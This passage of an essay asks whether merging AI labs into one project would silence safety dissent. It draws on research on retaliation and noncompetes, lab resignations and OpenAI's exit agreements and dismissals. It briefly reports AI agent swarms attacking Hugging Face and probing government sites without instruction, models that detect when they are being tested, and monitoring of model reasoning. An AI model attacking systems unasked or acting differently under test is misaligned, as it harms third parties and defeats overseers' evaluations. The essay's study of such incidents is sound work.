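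| Sole project pays $1 million; outside job pays $800,000 for five years | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Sole project pays $750,000; outside job pays $250,000 for five years | $2.5 million | $750,000 |

If banks or software companies would pay a dissenting researcher $800,000, losing rival laboratories harms her much less. A pay cut inside the project also reduces her expected loss from dissenting, because she has less to lose.

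To make up for the missing rivals, protection would have to cut the chance of dismissal from 30 percent to 2 percent, which would bring the expected loss back to $75,000 with $3.75 million at stake. A law that only halved the chance of retaliation would leave her far more exposed than she is today. Suppose she thinks an objection has a one in ten chance of getting cancelled tests restored. Considering only the money, she would object if the tests were worth more than $750,000 to her with rivals around, or more than $11.25 million in a sole project.

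The chance of dismissal might not stay at 30 percent either. A sole project might fire researchers more readily than a company does today because they could not take their skills to a competitor, or less readily because it could not recruit trained replacements from one. Civil-service rules might also make dismissal slower and rarer in a state project. Some AI researchers are already rich enough to ignore a loss of this size, although forfeited equity can make leaving expensive even when rivals are hiring.

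### Do people report more when losing a job costs less?

No one has tested whether AI researchers dissent more when losing their jobs would cost them less, but economists have studied this question among ordinary American workers. Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of a worker's lost wages, so more generous benefits make dismissal less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in these benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

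The abstract of an earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 percent. This implies that fear of job loss was suppressing about 27 percent of the complaints workers would have made under full protection. That share is substantial, but far smaller than the fivefold drop in objections in the earlier illustration of a quiet project.

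The workers in this study reported physical danger to an outside authority, which is close to what a dissenting safety researcher would do. But the effect could be much smaller or larger for the researcher. Unemployment benefits are trivial beside a $1 million salary, while losing a whole field of work is much worse than an ordinary spell of unemployment. The workers also had a regulator to complain to, which staff in a secret project might not have.

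A study of sexual harassment gives a better idea of which complaints are never made. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026), Dahl and Knepper examined charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. They reasoned that if fear of dismissal keeps victims quiet, those with weaker cases will drop out first, so the agency should uphold a larger share of the charges that remain. This share rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percent for each percentage point increase in unemployment in a state's industry. In North Carolina, it rose by more than 30 percent after the state halved its unemployment benefits following the 2008 recession. The effect of unemployment was stronger in industries that employed more men and in workplaces with more male managers.

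If safety researchers behave similarly, managers of a sole project would still hear about clear failures but would miss many warnings based on ambiguous results. That would be a serious loss, because a premature declaration of safety is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. The managers might even be pleased, because a higher proportion of the objections they did hear would turn out to be justified.

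Fear of retaliation can also be worse when few other employers are available, as the American research organisation Equitable Growth notes in its summary of the paper. But Dahl and Knepper measured unemployment and benefits, not the number of employers, and both measures describe a temporary difficulty in finding work. A researcher who lost her place in a sole project might quickly find a good job but never work on the most advanced models again.

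### Noncompete agreements

A *noncompete agreement* bars people from joining or founding a competitor for some time after they leave an employer. This takes away the option of moving to a competitor, so noncompetes are the closest thing to a test of what happens to workers when their employer's competitors disappear.

Michigan banned noncompete agreements in 1905 and repealed the ban in March 1985, apparently by accident, in an antitrust reform. Noncompetes do not appear as a reason for the bill in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used the repeal to measure how much noncompetes restrict movement between employers. They used patents, which normally name both the inventor and the employer, to reconstruct the careers of 98,468 people who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan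 or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer.

After the repeal, the rate at which Michigan inventors, excluding those who worked for car makers, changed employers fell by 19.8 percent relative to the other states. Michigan's rate did not fall in absolute terms, but it did not keep up with the rise elsewhere. These results come from a January 2008 draft. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), also found that enforcement reduced mobility.

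Noncompetes restricted some inventors more than others. The draft measured how far an inventor's work built on the employer's own patents and how narrow the inventor's technical field was. An increase of one standard deviation in the first lowered the rate of moving by a further 11.0 percent, and the same increase in the second lowered it by 12.4 percent. Marx and colleagues explain the second result by comparing a programmer, who can take general skills to an unrelated industry, with a speech-recognition scientist, whose likely employers mostly compete with the present one. A specialist in testing frontier models for deception is more like the speech scientist. If she also knows one company's training system in detail, she belongs to both of the groups that noncompetes restricted most, and she may be among the people best placed to notice a danger.

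Noncompetes generally still apply to people whose employer has fired them, so the same agreement can keep an employee from leaving and make dismissal more frightening. Marx and colleagues wondered whether people in this position take fewer risks at work, but did not test it. Their study counts moves between jobs and has no measure of objections, so it supports the claim that noncompetes keep people from leaving, but not that they discourage dissent. It also probably understates the effect of a sole project, because a noncompete expires and applies to a limited set of competitors.

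Inventors could also escape Michigan's new rules by moving to another state. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that noncompetes drove knowledge workers to states that did not enforce them, especially those who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. A sole national project would remove that option, because no state would have another frontier laboratory. Starting a new company would be no easier. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement reduced both new business formation and inventors' moves between jobs, although it encouraged firms to invest in research.

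Noncompetes already affect some AI researchers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (April 2025) reported that London-based DeepMind kept some staff from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of *garden leave*, during which people stay on the payroll but do no work. Google defended the agreements as standard.

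A year of paid garden leave protects a dissenter's income better than her influence. The researcher in the example would lose no income if she had another job waiting at the end of it. But she would spend the year away from frontier models, and by the time she could act on her concerns at another laboratory, DeepMind might have released the model that worried her and built its successor.

British courts will enforce noncompete clauses only if the employer can show that they are reasonable, but many workers obey them anyway. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically lasting around six months. In a survey for an earlier government consultation, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce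 one. Challenging a clause is also risky, because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs. Similarly, even if dismissing a researcher for dissent were illegal, she might keep quiet if she doubted that she could afford to prove her case.

The British government now plans to change the law. In September 2026, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff published an open letter from 20 founders against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave (Dmytro Syzov, InternetUA, 2026). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. McCafferty (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted that he gave no details of how it would work, and the Budget later that month did little to clarify the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*,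 argues that employers would get round a ban by using garden leave more, a possibility the Department for Business and Trade had also raised.

California already refuses to enforce noncompetes, which helps explain why researchers there change laboratories so freely. However, neither California's rule nor a British ban would help staff in a sole project much, because they would have no competitor to join.

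### If the project paid badly

The calculation changes if the sole project is a government agency on civil-service pay. Suppose it pays the researcher $200,000 a year, while a company that merely uses AI would pay her $250,000. Over five years, she would earn $250,000 more if she were dismissed. If objecting carried a 30 percent chance of dismissal, her expected gain would be $75,000, so she would have no financial reason to keep quiet. Managers would also risk losing staff to better-paid work, which might make them treat their staff more carefully.

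This is a good objection to the claim that researchers always lose more by dissenting under a monopsony, but it does not apply to every state project. The US-China commission's proposal, for example, would have the government contract with existing AI companies, which could keep paying private-sector salaries. A government that badly needed scarce researchers could also exempt them from its usual pay scales.

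Even a badly paid researcher could lose access to the most advanced models and any influence over what happens to them. A researcher who accepts $200,000 a year when she could earn $250,000 elsewhere must value something else about the job at $50,000 a year or more, possibly much more. If working on the models is worth $800,000 a year to her, the whole job is worth $1 million, and she would lose as much if it ended as the well-paid researcher with the same outside option. Low pay would tend to drive away those who cared least about the work, leaving those who found it hardest to give up.

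Some researchers would want access to the models mainly to make them safer. A researcher who can keep her influence only by never objecting should place little value on it, but she can always tell herself that she is saving it for a more important dispute. After leaving, she could still warn the public if her contract allowed it. (In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that DeepMind staff were challenging a lifelong non-disparagement clause.) But she could no longer test the models, and her evidence would soon be out of date.

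Managers can also take away access without dismissing anyone. They can move a researcher to a team that never sees the newest model, and in a classified project the government can withdraw her security clearance. Her salary might stay the same, so a law that protected only her job and pay would not help her.

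## Resignations and resignation threats at competing AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, AI researchers have resigned over safety, or threatened to resign for other reasons, often enough to show what leaving can do while rival companies exist. Leaving can deprive an employer of skills that are hard to replace. Those who leave can found a rival and run it as they think best. A resignation can also show the public that somebody who knew the work was worried enough to give up the job. And those who leave take knowledge with them, to a competitor, a legislature or the press. Most resignations have more than one of these effects, and a sole project would not change them all equally.

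### The departures that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy, and researchers who had built GPT-3, then the company's best language model. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they planned to build AI carefully and lead other companies to adopt the same safeguards.

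The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic took rare skills with them, but OpenAI recovered well enough to release ChatGPT less than two years later. Anthropic's founding mattered more than the loss of staff, because dissenters at OpenAI could now move to another laboratory that worked on the most advanced models. Recruits could also put pressure on companies they had never worked for. Amodei describes asking people who had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, other companies became much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence, and the claim is hard to check because he calls the practice only "X".

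Anthropic also became a rival for OpenAI to race against. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and when Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 he blamed the race between the two companies. The 2020 departures therefore gave later dissenters somewhere to go but added to the competitive pressure they objected to. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have become if Anthropic's founders had stayed. They might have restrained it, or they might have become tame sceptics like the officials who doubted the Vietnam War.

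Founding a rival is the only option for departing researchers that a sole project would rule out by definition. They could still start a charity or a policy institute, but they could not build a frontier model to show that a more careful method works.

### The threat to move to Microsoft

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the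 board.

Almost nobody left, since the threat was enough, much as in the game between a researcher and her managers. Leaving was valuable to the staff because they could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which had the computing power and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. The staff were also valuable to the board, which would have controlled very little without them. Investors were pressing for Altman's return too, so the letter was probably not the only reason the board gave way.

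The obvious objection to counting this as a success for exit is that the threat did not promote caution. The directors who lost their seats included some of those most concerned about the dangers of AI. Many of the signers had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. In its public statement, the board had not accused Altman of any particular safety failure, so the staff were not clearly supporting recklessness, but they did defeat the board, whose job was to overrule management if it became reckless.

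That objection is sound. The option to leave gives large numbers of valuable staff leverage, which they may use to protect safety, a leader or the value of their shares. A careful board in a sole project could dismiss a reckless chief executive without fearing that 700 people would follow him to a competitor, and in that case the loss of exit would make the project safer. But if the chief executive were the careful one, and the overseers wanted to beat a foreign rival, the staff would have lost their best means of defending him.

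Staff in a sole project could still threaten to stop work together, though US law forbids federal employees to strike. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. The government employed nearly all American controllers, and it refused to rehire most of the strikers for twelve years. It ran a reduced flight schedule with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. A sole AI project with trained replacements, or with AI systems that could do much of the research, might survive a walkout similarly.

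During the crisis, OpenAI's board also reportedly asked Amodei to replace Altman and to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined. A merger would have prevented OpenAI's safety researchers from leaving for Anthropic, as one of the leading ones did six months later.

### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2026) links Sutskever's departure to disputes over how much priority safety should have. Leike explained his resignation on 17 May, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI broke up the team. On 28 May Leike announced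 that he was joining Anthropic to continue similar research.

Leike took his skill as a research leader and his knowledge of aligning advanced models from OpenAI to a direct competitor. His resignation was also a more specific public signal than most, because he named a resource that his team had lacked. More than two years later, The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) listed him among the insiders who had raised the alarm before Coxon.

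In a sole project, Leike could perhaps still have published his complaint, if his contract and secrecy law allowed it. He could not have continued his research elsewhere, because it needed frontier models and a lot of computing power. A university could have given him a salary and colleagues, but very little access to such models or computing power. He would have had to choose between arguing for more resources inside the project and giving up the research.

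Leike's case also gives some support to the objection that departures deprive a company of its critics. OpenAI lost both leaders of a safety team and then the team itself, much as the Nigerian railway lost the shippers who would have complained most. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time before he left. If he had been unable to leave, OpenAI would have kept a critic whose advice it was already rejecting. A company loses more when it loses critics who still win some arguments, but they have less reason to leave.

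Critics remained at OpenAI after the departures. In 2026 some of its staff signed a public letter calling for slower development, and others reportedly gave the warnings about model testing that executives dismissed. By then, OpenAI's problem seems to have been that too few managers listened.

### The letter of July 2026

In the public letter, staff at several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asked the US government to support a mechanism that would help "deliberately pace" AI development, at a time when AI systems were doing more and more of the research. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing.

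Signing was a form of voice that did not require anyone to resign. Competition among employers may still have helped the signers. A company that fired them would have risked losing them to a competitor. They could also ask for an industry-wide slowdown instead of asking their own employer to fall behind alone. Agreement among staff of competing companies also gives outsiders better evidence of a danger than the same number of signatures from one company, because the signers work under different managers and have seen different models.

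In a sole project, all 1,300 would have the same employer. They might find it easier to organise, and they could ask for a slowdown without needing the government to coordinate rival companies. But a single management could refuse and punish them all, and there would be no competitor to hire them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Late on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, American time, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Reports differ on the date. The Philadelphia Inquirer and Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, both give Tuesday, and Forlini (2026) gives 8 September. Nolan puts the announcement on Monday, and Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, implies that Coxon left on 9 September. The copy of Coxon's first post published by the Turkish outlet Harici is dated 9 September, probably because it was already Wednesday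 in Turkey.

He had spent three years researching pretraining at the two companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He warned of AI systems that would improve themselves, hack anything and acquire real power, and said that their builders believed the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also urged researchers who stayed to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions".

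In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would later have to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described models that can detect when researchers are testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust. According to Gizmodo, however, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed. Anthropic could presumably manage without a researcher who had arrived in the spring, so his resignation mattered almost entirely as a public signal.

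Coxon's warning was believable partly because resigning cost him his Anthropic shares. Staff receive their shares only after six months, and he left two months before that. If he had not believed the warning, he would have had good reason to wait. He still held shares in OpenAI and might have gained from damaging its main competitor, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

Two senior colleagues then supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there believed AI could kill all humans. In the rest of his post, quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal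 capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

These posts made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood his employer. Hubinger and Marks could probably have found work at another laboratory if Anthropic had fired them, which may have made it easier for them to speak. But Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophic risks for years, so agreeing with Coxon may have carried little risk there anyway. It is impossible to tell from this episode which factor mattered more.

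A resignation like Coxon's might remain more feasible in a sole project than the other kinds of exit, because he described his fears in general terms, which others could do without revealing classified information. Colleagues would be less likely to confirm those fears, since a project bound by secrecy law could forbid its staff to comment. The public would then have to weigh one former employee's word against the government's.

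General warnings are also hard to act on, as critics noticed at once. Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that current methods can produce superintelligence, thought the real danger was much narrower and came from AI agents that had hacking tools and weak safeguards and ran for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop building these agents and lose almost no expected revenue. An overseer who hears only that AI may kill everyone does not know which test to order or which model to hold back. Someone who could describe a particular cancelled test would be more useful, but secrecy law would be most likely to silence that person.

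### Who heard from the people who left

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, but does not appear to have testified to Congress. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also took part, but could not say how big the risk was, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). The council could at least compare what four companies and several former insiders told it, whereas with a sole AI project it would have only one company or agency to question.

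Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting the future of AI at OpenAI until 2024, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly so that he could speak more freely. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research charity. He told the senators that the AI companies were trying to automate all of AI research, and he estimated that they had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

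Kokotajlo's inside knowledge was more than two years old by then, so he quoted a recent public statement by Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, to describe the situation in 2026. Former employees can stay useful to outsiders for a long time if someone still at the frontier is free to publish. If they had left a secret project, they would soon know only about models that no longer mattered.

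### Did the resignation cause the pledges and pauses?

By 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, the heads of both companies had called for slower development. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised to do the same in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, as Lau and colleagues report, but announced no such commitments.

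The two companies changed their policies after the resignation, but Amodei gave other reasons. He said that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI took over more of the research. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him some reason not to credit a departing critic, so his account alone is not enough to determine whether the resignation caused the changes.

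The dates are better evidence. OpenAI had already halted development once in July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon left, it announced further restrictions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. By then, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Just before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Altman also said in his reply to Amodei that pacing had been a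 main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

Both companies were therefore under pressure to slow down before Coxon spoke. His resignation may have brought the pledges forward or made them harder to abandon, but the evidence does not show that they depended on it. The incidents may also explain much of the size of his audience. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", Fortune counted roughly 1 million views in two days. Coxon's audience was roughly a hundred times as large. The difference may partly reflect what each man said, but the public had also heard more about rogue agents by the time Coxon spoke.

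The later pauses have even weaker links to the resignation. On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that three days later it withheld its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public, citing safety concerns. The incidents are a far more likely cause than anything Coxon did.

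On 30 November, almost twelve weeks after his posts, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. By then there had been so many incidents, essays and hearings that nobody could isolate the effect of one resignation.

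Coxon's resignation had a more visible effect on politicians. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm in Congress within days, and The News International credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Competition had mixed effects in these months. Altman matched Anthropic's promise the day it was made, and a sole project would have no competitor to match. But both companies acknowledged that slowing down could let rivals gain on them, and a sole project would have that worry only about foreign rivals. Much would also depend on who ran the sole project. The week OpenAI paused training, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI could pause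 anyway, but in a state project the decision might have belonged to Trump or someone he had appointed.

### When rivalry keeps people quiet

Competition may also discourage the dissent it is supposed to protect. According to Marks, companies keep building dangerous systems partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and Coxon described the same belief among Anthropic's staff. A researcher who thinks her laboratory is the most careful may worry that objecting would slow it down, or that resigning publicly would damage it, and that a less careful one would then reach the frontier first. She has more reason to stay silent the more dangerous she thinks AI is.

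A sole project would remove this fear, at least about domestic rivals, but it would not necessarily make her speak. In the earlier game, leaving was worth 0.5 to a researcher with a good job waiting elsewhere, which was enough to make her managers give way. Suppose her fear of strengthening a careless competitor lowers that value by 0.6, to −0.1. Her managers could then safely ignore her, so she would keep quiet. A competitor therefore protects her dissent only if she would be willing to work there. If the competitors disappeared, so would her fear of helping them, but she would also have no comparable job to go to. Leaving would then be worth −0.5, as in the game's example of a sole project, and she would still keep quiet.

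Staff in a sole project could still fear losing to a foreign rival. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes had "excessive paranoia of China" as well as of OpenAI, and that this could help to justify pressing ahead. A government that had merged its laboratories to win a race would have even more reason to encourage that attitude, and could accuse objectors of helping the enemy.

No one knows how many people have stayed silent for fear of helping a competitor. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Sharma all spoke publicly, but people who stayed silent would have left no record. Nolan observes that before September 2026 Anthropic had largely avoided the kind of public criticism that OpenAI received from former staff. Anthropic's employees may have kept quiet because they thought every rival was worse, or they may have had less to complain about.

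## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and dismissals of 2026

Former employees may also keep quiet because they have promised to. Private companies in the United States can generally enforce such promises, because the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not employers. Until 2024, OpenAI got these promises by threatening to take back equity that its staff had already earned. In 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers without publicly explaining exactly what they had done, and the researchers say this has frightened their former colleagues. Other laboratories were hiring throughout, so a company can restrict what its staff say even when they can find work elsewhere.

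### The exit papers

Much of the pay at OpenAI came as equity, a claim on the company's future value. This equity *vested* over several years, and once equity vests, it normally belongs to the employee. But when people left, OpenAI asked them to sign exit agreements with a *non-disparagement clause*, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity. The agreements also barred signers from revealing that the clause existed. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to decide.

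Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger laws, puts the sum he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo has said it was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The researcher in the earlier example could expect to lose $75,000 by objecting while rivals were hiring. Kokotajlo stood to lose roughly 25 times as much, and a new job would not have replaced the money. A competitor that badly wanted him might have covered the loss with a signing bonus, but he was leaving the industry for research and public warnings, where nobody pays such bonuses. Senior and long-serving staff usually hold the most equity, so under the exit agreements, criticizing the company would also have cost the best-informed people the most.

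Because the clause was secret, outsiders also had no way of knowing that the silence of former staff was weak evidence of their approval.

Vox revealed the exit agreements on 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike publicly explained his resignation. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then reported on company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. Within a week of the first article, the company had dropped the clause from its standard exit agreements and released most former staff from it. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and write that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

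Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back equity may well be true, but it is poor evidence that the threat to do so did no harm. If almost everyone signed the exit agreement, OpenAI had little occasion to carry out the threat.

In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress from Massachusetts, described one example of what former staff had to disclose. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. A lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI would probably have covered that disclosure.

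In July 2024, after the company's retreat, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI about the agreements and the May launch of its GPT-4 Omni model. Company leaders had reportedly rushed the model's safety tests to meet the launch date, despite employees' worries about the schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". If the report is right, the rushed testing came close to a premature safety declaration.

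Current staff could also feel restricted without signing anything new. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered fit to publish. He had already left the company and had been in a dispute with it, so his account needs some caution.

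### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported crimes, while the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

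They made four requests of the AI companies:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to provide an anonymous way of reporting dangers to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise these dangers in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

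OpenAI had largely conceded the first request a few weeks earlier. The last request is much harder for any company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the official channels had failed and then publish confidential material. The signers accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

Six of the 13, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The company had already promised not to touch vested equity, so they must have feared something else, such as losing their jobs or being shut out of important work.

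### The dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. OpenAI's first statement accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company described their conduct as a breach of trust. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

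Korbak's case concerns his contacts with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. OpenAI gave Korbak the job of explaining the records to METR and answering its technical questions. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote later. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the attack, OpenAI referred him to the assessments by METR and Redwood, as a follow-up letter from his office shows.

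OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company had checked their personal phones. It reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging service Signal.

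OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks that autumn. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected someone of passing model designs to an outside expert, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A leaked design can also be a safety problem if it helps a less careful developer.

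### The researchers' answer

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow and answer the accusations one at a time.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. In the letter, the three reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time, and that METR would not have trusted the company without close communication.

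Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies doing. He was trying to get several AI companies to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can detect dangerous intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He could hardly have done this work without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

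Wang gives an explanation unrelated to evaluators. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked for the access to be removed.

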